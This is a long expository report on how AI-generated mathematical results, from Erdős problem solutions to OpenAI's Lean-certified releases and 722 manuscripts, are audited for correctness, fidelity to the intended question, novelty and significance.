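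The five solutions also differ in importance. The solution to problem 652 follows immediately from a known theorem about points and curves. Aletheia cited the theorem with the wrong exponents and attributed it to a paper in which the team could not find it. The solution to problem 1051 shows that a certain sum of fractions built from a very rapidly growing sequence must be irrational. Mathematicians generalized this result substantially in a follow-up paper, again with help from Aletheia, and their choice to build on it is reasonable evidence that it is significant.

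Neither 13 in 700 nor 5 in 700 measures how often Aletheia succeeds at research, because the first figure includes answers that already existed and both depend on how many easy problems the list contained. Feng and colleagues conclude that the problems they resolved had stayed open because they were obscure, not because they were hard. The study is therefore good evidence about how many correct answers still matter after inspection, but much weaker evidence about how deep a problem Aletheia could solve.

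### AlphaProof Nexus and the meaning of "density"

Less should go wrong when both the problem and the proof are in Lean. AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, searches for formal proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) reports that the system solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem.

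The 9 and the 353 are both counts of formal statements. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, say the 353 were all the Erdős statements that volunteers had by then added to Formal Conjectures, an open library of unsolved problems in Lean. Some are parts of one problem, and others are variants from the commentary on a problem. The nine proofs concern seven problems, four of which Adamczewski and Bloom consider unambiguously resolved. In two others, the system settled only some of the parts or a variant, and both problems remain open.

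The answer to the seventh, problem 741, depends on what "density" means. The density of a set of whole numbers is the proportion of the numbers up to N that belong to it, as N grows. This proportion may never settle on one value, so mathematicians also use upper density, the highest level it keeps returning to, and lower density, the lowest. AlphaProof Nexus disproved part of the problem for density in the exact sense and proved it for upper density. The question is still open for lower density. Bloom's site now lists the problem as solved, but that required a decision about what Erdős meant, which could not be settled by the kernel.

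Tsoukalas and colleagues, quoted in The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems*, suggest that formal verification can filter which proofs merit human review. This is useful because it removes every invalid proof, and the system also exposed faulty formalizations. People must still work out how much of a problem each surviving proof resolves.

### Bolzano and the authors of the questions

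Unlike Erdős, mathematicians who posed problems in recent papers can still say what they meant. Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) took advantage of this in *Bolzano*. They used language models to extract about 3,800 open problems from four collections of papers and gave each one to Bolzano, an open-source system developed mainly at Charles University in Prague.

In each round of Bolzano, a language model called the prover attempts the problem, then a verifier model criticizes the attempt and updates a set of notes for the next round. Bolzano can run several provers in parallel, but these experiments used only one. The models had no web search, no code and no proof assistant. A wrong lemma can therefore enter the notes, and later rounds may repeat it in increasingly confident terms. All of Bolzano's output is provisional until a person or a formal system has checked it.

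| Source of the problems | Problems | Flagged as promising | Counted as solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New preprints in combinatorics and algorithms | 1,600 | 250 | 90 |
| Papers at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science | 420 | 41 | 4 |
| Papers from earlier conferences in the field | 900 | 57 | 40 |
| Work associated with a combinatorics workshop in Prague | 880 | 137 | 80 |
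| Total | 3,800 | 485 | 214 |

The total of 214 mixes two kinds of evidence. For STOC, the team counted only the four results that it had checked carefully and that the source papers' authors had confirmed, though for two of these the authors had read only the main idea. The other 210 are estimates based partly on language models' judgements and partly on authors' replies, and the team considers them reasonable on that basis. By these figures, 47 percent of the flagged answers outside STOC were solutions, compared with 10 percent within it. The true yield is unknown, but the gap doesn't prove that the estimates are inflated, because the team chose four STOC results to send out and more of the 41 may be right.

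For one of those two, Bolzano constructed a polynomial of degree four in two variables, with rational coefficients and a convex, bowl-like graph. It is zero or negative at exactly one point, and that point does not have rational coordinates. A computer asked to give a solution in fractions would therefore fail, although a solution exists. The source paper had raised the question because it bears on how algorithms for such problems can prove that they have succeeded.

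Zámečník and colleagues list the failures they saw: missing assumptions, proofs of weaker versions of the question, invalid arguments, and rediscoveries of known results. Apart from the invalid arguments, these failures can occur even when every step of the proof is sound, and a rediscovery may be flawless. The team's audit therefore requires both that the source paper support the claimed problem under its intended reading and that the proof be substantially correct. They do not report how often each failure occurred, so one cannot compare their losses with those in the Gemini study stage by stage.

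They sent a few hundred solutions to the source papers' authors, some of whom plan to include the results in revised versions. Of all the tests of significance in these studies, this one takes the least effort, because the person who asked a question is already motivated to read the answer. It works while such letters are rare, but an author who receives forty, like a journal editor, has more to read than time to read it.

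### Successes without a denominator

Feng and colleagues and the Bolzano team both published the number of problems they had tried, which most announcements omit. In his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not" (quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom). If a laboratory publishes only its five new solutions, readers cannot tell whether it tried five problems or 700.

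Tao also objected that developers often don't disclose the cost, the amount of human guidance, or how much of a solution was already in the literature. The last is hard to judge even with full disclosure. Nature's *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* reports that some AI solutions to Erdős problems mostly reworked existing techniques, as many human papers do.

Another bias comes from the order in which problems are solved. Machines solve the easy and neglected ones first, so the early successes make the list look easier than it is. The remaining problems are harder on average, so a better model may solve fewer problems than its predecessor did. A monthly count of solved problems would therefore overstate the machines' ability at first and understate their improvement later.

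Tao maintains a public wiki of AI contributions to Erdős problems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes it as an observational record of many kinds of activity, and counts distinct problems separately from entries because several entries can concern the same problem. The wiki makes individual claims much easier to trace and correct. But it depends on what people report, so it cannot show how many attempts went unreported.

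### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

FrontierMath Erdős deals with this bias by using problems that Bloom selected before any model tried them. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), from Epoch AI, an organization that measures AI progress, presents the benchmark as a more rigorous replacement for the informal use of Erdős problems to track AI. Bloom had criticized that use because the problems vary so much in difficulty and importance.

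From the 652 problems still open in August 2026, Bloom chose the ones he found most difficult and interesting. He required that a solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal and interest many people in the field if a human had found it. His selection contains 68 formal conjectures covering 65 problems. He calls the choice personal and subjective, and seven of the problems concern one of his favourite topics, sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum.

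Bloom also addressed the fidelity of the formal statements before models attempted proofs. Fifty of the statements come from the Formal Conjectures library, and where it had several for one problem, Bloom picked the one that best represents it. Software translated the other 18 into Lean, and he reviewed each. Where Erdős's wording could be read as more than one question, Bloom chose one. A model then has to prove the statement or its negation, and success is determined using comparator, the tool for checking untrusted Lean proofs.

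Five models each had one attempt at each of the 68 conjectures, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and varied settings, GPT-6 Astra brought its total to five. This total is not comparable with the other models' results, because they did not get the same extra attempts. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or at least $44,000 per resolved conjecture.

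These figures probably understate mathematical ability. A model may find a correct argument but fail to formalize it, especially if the argument needs standard theorems that Mathlib lacks. The benchmark also gives no credit for partial results. However, all five solutions met a standard of significance that Bloom had set before seeing them. According to Epoch AI, Bloom estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. The counterexample to the unit-distance conjecture was one of the earlier successes on famous problems.

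Problem 1, the oldest of the five, dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of 2 from 1 to 2^(n−1) form such a set, and Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. The best earlier construction brought the fraction down to about 0.22. GPT-6 Astra proved that for any positive fraction, however small, some such set has a largest number below that fraction of 2^n. It also proved this in the main run, but at a cost of $405, so Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it in the score.

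Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, turned out to have a short proof. The conjecture states that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points, where a tree is a connected graph without cycles. For each ordering of the graph's points, the proof counts the points that share an edge with the first, then adds up these counts. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. An inductive argument shows that if the graph lacks some tree with k points, the total is at most (k − 2)n!. Dividing both by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2, so any graph with more edges contains every tree with k points.

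Specialists had worked on this conjecture for decades and proved many special cases, so it did not stay open because it was obscure. The proof also suggests that machine proofs of important theorems need not be long and opaque. Problem 571 concerns how many edges a graph can have before it must contain a given pattern. Bloom considers its proof, by contrast, the hardest of the five and expects people to need some time to understand it and its relation to earlier work.

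### Where the experts' time went

None of these studies breaks down the hours experts spent. Feng and colleagues come closest, reporting that searching the literature and establishing what Erdős had meant took longer than checking correctness. Yet experts had to check about 200 proofs for correctness, but only 63 correct answers for fidelity to Erdős's intent, and fewer still for novelty. On average, then, an answer that reached the later stages must have taken much longer there than a proof took to check for correctness.

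In FrontierMath Erdős, the checker verified the proofs, and Bloom audited each formal statement's fidelity to the original problem once, however many models and attempts followed. AlphaProof Nexus also started from statements that people had written in advance, so early formalization is not enough by itself. Somebody has to resolve ambiguities, such as the one about density, before the run. Bloom also judged significance beforehand, when he selected the 65 problems from 652. Adamczewski and Bloom do not say how long the selection or the statement audits took.

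First Proof, a set of research questions that mathematicians compiled to test AI, gives a rough measure of how much refereeing the alternative requires. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, thirty referees reviewed 39 prose submissions in its second round, with two or three assigned to each. That is 78 to 117 reviews for ten problems, and the organizers would need new reviews for every new system. The referees considered correctness, novelty, exposition and citations together, so their effort does not divide neatly among the three questions either.

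Novelty is hard to judge even when a problem was certainly open, because an unpublished answer can still be a slight variation on a known method. GPT-6 Astra proved problem 126 four times, and Bloom's initial impression is that the proofs contain three distinct arguments. He has written informal explanations of all five solutions but calls them placeholders until experts prepare proper papers. The record for problem 571 lists 41 hours of machine time and a cost of $617, but there is no corresponding figure for the people who have to understand the proof.

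## Two OpenAI releases compared: the unit-distance counterexample and ten Lean-certified results

In May 2026 OpenAI announced a counterexample to one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, and nine mathematicians published a proof they had rewritten for human readers. A proof checker certified the argument weeks later, after people had understood it. In August the company announced ten results at once, each with a proof in Lean. Most specialists started reading this work only after it had been certified.

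### A counterexample from number theory

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. His best construction was a square grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so sixteen different steps between grid points have length √65. A point well inside the grid therefore has 16 neighbours at that distance, and shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes those distances one unit. Using numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways as n grows, the number of unit distances grows as n^(1 + c/log log n) for some positive constant c. The exponent approaches 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no construction could keep it above a fixed number greater than 1. The best upper bound, n^(4/3), dates from 1984.

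OpenAI's model kept the exponent above 1, and *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how. Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model replaced these with the integers of larger number systems called number fields. Each element of a suitable field corresponds to a point with f complex coordinates, where f grows with the field. If one coordinate has absolute value 1, all of them do.

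The construction takes a bounded window W of such points and a set U of elements with absolute value 1. If w and w + u both lie in W for some u in U, their first coordinates are exactly one unit apart in the plane. Keeping only the first coordinates therefore turns W into a planar set with many unit distances. Suppose W has at most A^f points and each has on average at least B^f partners at distance 1, where A and B are fixed numbers greater than 1. Then the planar set, with n points, has at least n^(1+ε)/2 unit distances, where ε = log B / log A does not depend on f.

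The hard part is keeping B above 1. In most sequences of fields the points thin out too fast as f grows, but Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in 1964 how to build sequences that avoid this. According to Will Sawin, one of the nine, specialists had not tried them because nothing suggests that the choice of field matters. The natural way to generalize Erdős's grid is to fix a field and enlarge the window, and that gives exactly Erdős's bound for every field. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample from fields of bounded degree and made no progress.

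### What the nine mathematicians added

Before OpenAI announced the proof on 20 May, two of its employees, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, asked Daniel Litt to check it because he knew the number theory involved. He was soon convinced and spent the following weekend on possible variants, which suggests that the checking began days before the announcement.

The published proof is simpler than the model's. The model used many primes at once and had to balance them against the growth of the fields. After reading its proof, Sawin saw that a single prime is enough, and the group worked out an example with the prime 101. The whole argument now takes a few pages and requires only a first or second graduate course in algebraic number theory. Victor Wang thinks people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been a bit longer.

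The group also noted that one step of the proof resembles an argument by Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh, and that earlier work by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna would have made the model's balancing unnecessary. Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the model's paper did not properly cite such work, although the model had in some sense been exposed to all of it.

Bloom asked whether the proof had taught anyone something new about discrete geometry and answered "a moderated yes". Number theory evidently has more to contribute there than people suspected, but the counterexample brings no new geometric tools, as a proof of the conjecture probably would have. Gowers would have recommended the paper to *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. He also proposed measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest list of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. He guesses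 that the list for this proof is short, and its first hint would be to look for a counterexample. Experts should also find such a proof easy to digest because it contains few new ideas, so the May result is a favourable case.

Others quickly built on the counterexample, which is better evidence of its significance than praise in the first week. The nine authors' example gives an exponent of only about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Sawin's *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026) raised it to 1.014114, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). Senger used the revival of interest to release his own unfinished work on the upper bound. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a public discussion of the best exponent that began the day after the announcement. By August, OpenAI had listed five papers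 that followed from the result, including one in which Bloom, Sawin and two others disprove the sum-product conjecture for real numbers.

Formal proofs came later. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line proof that assumes two theorems from the earlier literature. The blog post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reports that on 26 June Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a formal proof that assumes only the axioms. By then mathematicians had accepted the theorem and were using its ideas.

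### Ten results for $2,000

On 1 August OpenAI released results on ten problems that, by its account, had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists new bounds for sphere packing and error-correcting codes, a group that is not sofic, a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, lower bounds for arithmetic circuits, a theorem on repeated quantum games, a hardness result for a lattice problem related to cryptography, Ehrhart's volume conjecture, and two results on problems of Erdős. An internal version of the model Astra found the arguments. People used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument in Lean. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the manuscripts total 249 pages and that the Lean files contain no unproved steps.

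OpenAI put the price of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at roughly $2,000 for all ten, or about $200 each on average. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, took it to be under $2,000 for each problem. The figure leaves out the writing and the formalization. It also leaves out failures, whose number OpenAI did not give. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

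Specialists did begin to study some of the ten results. One concerns sofic groups, which permutations of finite sets can imitate as closely as one likes. Since 1999 nobody had known whether every group is sofic. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that he engaged with the new proof as he would with a human's. He and his colleagues found it less novel than it first appeared, because the key step combined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019. The Rényi Institute in Budapest traces it to work by its researcher Gábor Kun, some of it joint with Andreas Thom. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports no substantive error in the construction, and reports that Fournier-Facio then produced further examples by the same criterion. In September *Spectral gap, internality of relative commutants, and non-hyperlinear groups* (2026)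 cited the construction in a study of a related class of groups.

Henry Yuen's experience with the quantum result was less happy. The theorem concerns how fast the chance of winning falls when two players must win many copies of a game at once. Yuen had proved a weaker version in 2016, and OpenAI's proof starts where his paper stopped. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* he presumes that the proof is correct, since it has a Lean formalization, but says he needs time to digest it. In the rest of his reaction, reproduced by thezvi, he thought he could check the calculations in an afternoon but still would not know why anyone would try this approach or what else it could prove. He also said that the manuscript dwelt on routine preliminaries and introduced the crucial step in its fourth section without comment.

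### What an auditor has to read

In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) measured the August files. Kallel is a strategic consultant and El Louadi works at a management school in Tunis, and they leave the correctness of the mathematics to others. The Lean proofs total 20.6 MB, while the statements, which OpenAI had put into twelve separate files, total 55.6 KB. That is 379 bytes of proof for every byte of statement, and nobody needs to read the proofs to judge the statements' fidelity. The statement about Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long.

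Its length is misleading, however. The twelve files contain 38 theorem statements and 218 local definitions, which were written for the project instead of taken from Mathlib. The statement on spherical codes needs 60 of them, the one on the lattice problem needs 40, and the one that non-sofic groups exist needs only three. Many people have read Mathlib's definitions, proved theorems about them and noticed errors. A local definition has no such history, so the auditor has to compare it with the standard meaning clause by clause.

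One of the conditions in Connes's conjecture shows what this involves. A group has infinite conjugacy classes, or is ICC, if it is infinite and every element g except the identity has infinitely many conjugates hgh⁻¹. In Lean one could write:

```
def IsICC (G : Type) [Group G] : Prop :=
  Infinite G ∧ ∀ g : G, g ≠ 1 → (conjugatesOf g).Infinite
```

The kernel would accept the definition without the clause `g ≠ 1`, but no group would satisfy it because the identity has only one conjugate. Every theorem that assumed the definition would then be vacuously true. The kernel would also accept the definition without its second half, but then every infinite group would satisfy it.

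Other definitions take more knowledge to judge. Connes's conjecture also requires Kazhdan's property (T). Roughly, if a group with this property acts by rotations on a Hilbert space and barely moves some vector, it leaves some nonzero vector in that space fixed. Lean sorts its types into levels called universes, and OpenAI's definition considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Kallel and El Louadi flag this restriction as a question for an expert to settle. It is harmless for countable groups, because any space that violated the condition would contain a separable one that also violated it, and every separable Hilbert space has a copy in the lowest universe. This argument takes only two lines, but following it requires knowledge of both functional analysis and Lean.

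A formal statement without local definitions can still differ from the intended claim. Kallel and El Louadi report that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture bounds the density of a packing within a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. The intended claim needs one constant c for all packings, but the formal statement let c depend on the packing. The two versions differ only in the order of two quantifiers, and the proof was among the most careful formalizations of its time.

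They complain that the files import all of Mathlib without using its definitions, but they do not count how many of the 218 local definitions had a counterpart there. Where Mathlib lacks a concept, an author has to define it locally. Their advice to use library definitions wherever they exist would therefore shorten some audits a great deal and others hardly at all.

The repository's metadata records the whole development as "agent-reviewed". Kallel and El Louadi first take this to mean that no human expert checked the statements, but later concede that it shows only what OpenAI recorded. They contrast this with May, when named mathematicians vouched for the result. The contrast is real but slightly overstated, because OpenAI did send Yuen and a few others a manuscript a couple of days before the August release, though Yuen was too busy to look at it.

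They also acknowledge that they compare two cases from one laboratory, chosen because both were well documented, and that byte counts are a crude proxy for reading effort. The crudeness of that proxy weakens their claim that the August results were no harder to check than the May result. They base the claim on the smaller amount of text per result, but a few pages of familiar number theory may well take less effort to read than 223 lines about von Neumann algebras. The non-sofic group also complicates their account that the two releases were received differently, because it came out in August and mathematicians were soon building on it.

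### More claims than audits

Kallel and El Louadi describe the general problem in terms of rates. Let *g* be the cost of generating one certified claim, *a* the expert hours needed for a competent statement audit, and *H* the expert hours a subfield has available each month. The number of new claims a month is at most the budget divided by *g*, and the number of audits is at most *H*/*a*. Machines push *g* towards zero but don't change *a* or *H* nearly as much, because an audit takes expertise and the number of experts changes slowly.

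Suppose a subfield can spare 200 expert hours a month and each audit takes 20, so experts can complete 10 audits a month. If machines deliver 300 certified claims a month, the backlog grows by 290 a month and reaches 3,480 after a year. Halving the length of an audit barely helps, since the backlog still grows by 280 a month. To keep up, the experts would need 6,000 hours a month or would have to finish each audit in 40 minutes.

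Using a proof checker also removes an incidental check of the statement's fidelity. A referee who reads a proof line by line has to understand the objects in it, and so notices when the statement is odd. When a proof checker takes over that reading, auditing the statement becomes a separate job, and a less attractive one, because the auditor no longer learns a technique along the way.

The August release illustrates this second effect better than it tests the arithmetic. OpenAI's ten results were spread over eight areas of mathematics and computer science, so most areas received only one or two, a manageable load at 20 hours each. If the audits did not happen, probably nobody had both the right expertise and a reason to spend days on another organization's claim. H therefore depends on willingness as much as on the number of experts. In May, when the problem was famous and the proof was short,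 nine people volunteered.

Kallel and El Louadi also misread the $2,000 as the cost of a single problem. Correcting this makes g even smaller, which helps their argument. A more serious simplification is that the model treats every certified claim as work for an auditor. If nobody intends to use 250 of the 300 results, auditing those would be wasted effort and the real backlog is 40 a month, though somebody still has to pick out the other 50.

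### Can a machine judge fidelity?

If machines could do the audits, a would fall as well. Kallel and El Louadi hold that this is impossible in principle, for a reason they take from the philosopher James Fetzer. In 1988 Fetzer joined the debate that De Millo, Lipton and Perlis had started about proving programs correct. He argued that a formal proof relates formal objects to each other. It can show that a program fits a mathematical model of a computer, but not that the physical computer fits the model, because that relation is not formal.

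Kallel and El Louadi replace the physical computer with a mathematical question. Let Q be the question as mathematicians understand it and S a formal statement of it. To prove that S expresses Q, a machine needs Q in formal terms, so somebody writes a second formal statement, S′. The machine may then prove that S and S′ are equivalent, but somebody still has to know that S′ expresses Q, which is the original problem again. They conclude that the regress can end only when a person judges, without further proof, that some formal statement means what was asked.

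Fetzer's argument shows that the last step, judging whether the formal statement matches the original question, cannot be a derivation, but it does not show that a human must take that step. A language model could read the papers that posed the question, compare them with the formal statement and give a verdict. Its verdict would be fallible, but so is an expert's, and no derivation certifies that either.

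Kallel and El Louadi answer part of this when they discuss autoformalization. They rightly note that developers test such systems on informal and formal statements that people have already paired, so a good score cannot certify a match for a new question. Human auditors also learned from old examples and have no guarantee of being right on new questions, so the relevant measure for both is how often they are wrong.

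A better reason for caution is that a model's mistakes may not be independent. In August one model found the arguments and formalized them, and an agent reviewed the result. A model that misunderstands property (T) when it writes a definition may misunderstand it in the same way when it reviews one. People share misunderstandings too, as when Bloom's site copied a problem that Erdős had misstated. To measure the difference, researchers could plant errors in some formal statements, give the statements to specialists and to several models, and compare which errors each misses. If the models missed no more than the specialists did, and different models missed different errors, *a* would fall sharply and the cap on audits would rise.

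### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

The August result that caused the most trouble concerns the group von Neumann algebra, an algebra that mathematicians build from a group. Different groups can have the same algebra. For example, there are two groups with four elements. One has an element that returns to the identity only after four steps, while every element of the other returns after at most two. Both groups have the same algebra, which consists of four copies of the complex numbers. Multiplying a suitable infinite group by each of them produces two different infinite groups that also share an algebra.

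According to Weisstein's *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, Alain Connes conjectured that an ICC group with property (T) cannot share its algebra with a different group. The ICC condition excludes the easy examples, which contain non-identity elements that commute with everything and so have only one conjugate each. OpenAI claimed that there is an infinite family of different groups that meet both conditions and share one algebra.

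Within a day, a critic claimed to have traced the whole Lean development and found that the groups were not ICC, which would make the construction irrelevant to the conjecture. Kallel and El Louadi report that a mathematician at OpenAI publicly rebutted the critique and that commentators found an apparent error in its group theory. They add that others noticed that the text looked machine-written and that the critic's institution seemed to exist only as a website, while some participants asked language models which side was right. On 28 August, Kallel and El Louadi considered the dispute unresolved and knew of no specialist who had publicly reported reading the 223 lines.

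They treat the affair as a failure to judge fidelity. Yet by their own description, the formal theorem includes the ICC condition, defined in the standard way. The kernel has therefore checked that the groups satisfy it, and the critique could be right only if the kernel had accepted an invalid proof. That was conceivable after a summer of bugs in Lean, although OpenAI had also configured the release for a second, independent kernel. The certificate did not establish that the local definitions of property (T), the algebra and its isomorphisms were right, but the critique did not dispute those definitions. People argued for weeks about a point that a certificate is supposed to settle, which suggests that few of them could read one.

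Other proofs have since made the dispute largely moot. *ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou 2026) gives a pair of groups that refutes the conjecture. Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by 27 July, five days before OpenAI's announcement. GPT-5.6 Sol and other AI tools found most of the construction under his guidance, and Lean checked selected parts. But the paper is some twenty pages of ordinary prose. Zhou reorganized and checked it himself, and several mathematicians commented on it.

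Zhou also explains what his construction shares with OpenAI's. Both combine an infinite commutative group D with a second group H, which permutes the elements of D, to form a larger group. The algebra of the larger group depends on D only through a probability space and the way H moves the points of that space, not through how the elements of D add up. OpenAI kept H fixed and used two versions of D, one in which adding any element to itself gives the identity and one in which some elements reach the identity only when four copies are added. A similar difference separates the two groups with four elements. Zhou kept D and H fixed and changed how H acts on D. He describes OpenAI's groups as ICC without reservation.

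Anthropic's website has a further counterexample, using different groups, in *Two non-isomorphic ICC property (T) groups with isomorphic group von Neumann algebras*. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* concludes that the falsity of the conjecture would no longer depend solely on OpenAI's argument, even if someone later found a flaw in it. It adds that Zhou's result is independent of OpenAI's project but is not purely human corroboration, since he also used a model.

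So Connes's conjecture in its original form appears to be false. OpenAI's stronger claim has less support. Zhou and the Anthropic manuscript each give one pair of groups, while OpenAI gives an infinite family, which also answers Sorin Popa's question of whether only finitely many such groups can share an algebra. That answer still depends on OpenAI's proof and on the local definitions in its statement.

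The rival counterexamples did more to resolve the confusion than the quarrel over the critique did, although Kallel and El Louadi mention them as part of it. Because proofs were easy to generate, there were several of the same conclusion, and specialists could read at least one of them. This helps only when somebody cares enough about a conclusion to prove it again.

### Specifications for software

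Kallel and El Louadi think their argument carries over exactly to software. A programmer who wants a verified program writes a formal specification of what the program should do, and a checker confirms that the code meets it. Whether the specification captures what the programmer wanted is again a question of fidelity. For example, if the specification of a sorting routine requires only that the output be in ascending order, a routine that always returns an empty list meets it.

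The August release includes a higher-stakes theorem that finding the lattice point closest to a given point is hard, even approximately. Encryption schemes meant to withstand quantum computers rely on the difficulty of such problems. OpenAI's formal statement defines its own Turing machines and its own version of the complexity class NP, so the theorem is only as meaningful as those definitions. Kallel and El Louadi take no position on whether the definitions are right. They recommend that anyone who wants to rely on such a result first send the statement to specification review, whatever certificate comes with it.

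They expect this review to become the bottleneck as language models write more code and more proofs about code, because it is as scarce and as poorly rewarded as a statement audit in mathematics. They recommend that organizations treat the model as a source of hypotheses, keep the checker independent of it, and assign the review to named people with time set aside for it. They are more cautious about compliance rules and financial models, where formal checks cover only part of correctness. Their main advice there is never to report a passed check as if it had settled what the rules were supposed to say.

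## OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 and how readers sorted them

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts in a GitHub repository. The ten results of August had left most fields with one or two statements to audit, whereas the October release included 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science alone.

Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that OpenAI used the same unreleased model for its 8 September claim to have resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, and that the work took about 88 hours, plus 17 for formalization and checking. OpenAI claims to have shown that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity in finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, called the problem "apparently" solved but wants the proof examined. OpenAI denies an allegation that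 it used the data and ideas of two mathematicians who were working on the problem.

### What the figures count

OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems in an internal evaluation, which it had expanded because the model had outgrown its existing mathematics tests. It sorted the published manuscripts into 372 "families", each of which can contain a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. An average result took roughly as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. In *On mass-produced math* (2026), a survey published four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer put the cost of this computation very roughly at between $100 and $1,000.

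Press reports mix manuscripts with groups, so each figure needs its denominator.

| What was counted | Number | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Groups published | 372 (9%) | about 4,000 problems posed |
| Groups claimed as full solutions | about 234 (63%) | 372 groups |
| Groups claimed as special cases | about 100 (27%) | 372 groups |
| Groups whose result is a counterexample | 78 (21%) | 372 groups |
| Groups with a summary of the model's reasoning | 10 (3%) | 372 groups |
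| Main results with a Lean proof | about 300 (42%) | apparently 722 manuscripts |
| Manuscripts withdrawn by 7 October | 3 (0.4%) | 722 manuscripts |
| Other manuscripts revised in the first days | 14 (2%) | 722 manuscripts |

The 42 percent figure is the least clear. Leech and colleagues apply it to the 372 problems, which would mean about 156 have a certificate. But Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports 300 formalized results, which is 42 percent of the 722 manuscripts and 81 percent of the 372 problems. The percentage therefore probably counts one main result per manuscript. It could also be right for groups if OpenAI had formalized everything in some groups and nothing in the others, but it formalized only part of at least one group.

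The 9 percent figure isn't the model's success rate either, because the 372 groups include partial solutions and some errors, and leave out any correct answers that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants the company to also list the problems its model failed to solve. That list would show how hard the 4,000 problems were, which the total alone does not show.

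Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the questions in the manuscripts were so specialized, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. They suggested that the model had posed these questions itself. OpenAI did not respond on this point, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If they are right, the release contains some evidence against Lehalle's claim that a machine cannot find important problems, since specialists could now judge whether any of the model's own questions were good.

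### Withdrawals and repairs

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated the central argument of one and a construction on which the other two relied. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), which relays a report by Retraction Watch, OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs, correcting statements, clarifying hypotheses and dependencies, and updating a citation. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. In Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI credits its internal audit, whereas Infobae, drawing on Scientific American, credits outside experts.

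These counts cover the first two days. On 29 November Infobae still reported three withdrawals, but it was relying on October reports, so three is best read as a minimum. OpenAI records later corrections in a public log and keeps the earlier versions. The 17 affected manuscripts are 2.4 percent of the total, but this is a poor estimate of the share that contain errors, because hardly anyone had read the others.

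Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, was not surprised that one error spread to several manuscripts. He thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, which would have kept out mistakes of this kind.

Errors can spread further when new results depend on each other. One manuscript concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no such algorithm exists, but the question for fractions remained open. The model's 62-page proof that no algorithm exists for fractions relies on two other new results from the release, and Leech and colleagues describe both as unconfirmed. If the proof's own reasoning and the two results each had a 90 percent chance of being right, independently of one another, the whole argument would have a 73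 percent chance.

Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the 420 or so that lack a Lean proof. Assigning two referees to each, the minimum that First Proof used, would require about 840 reports.

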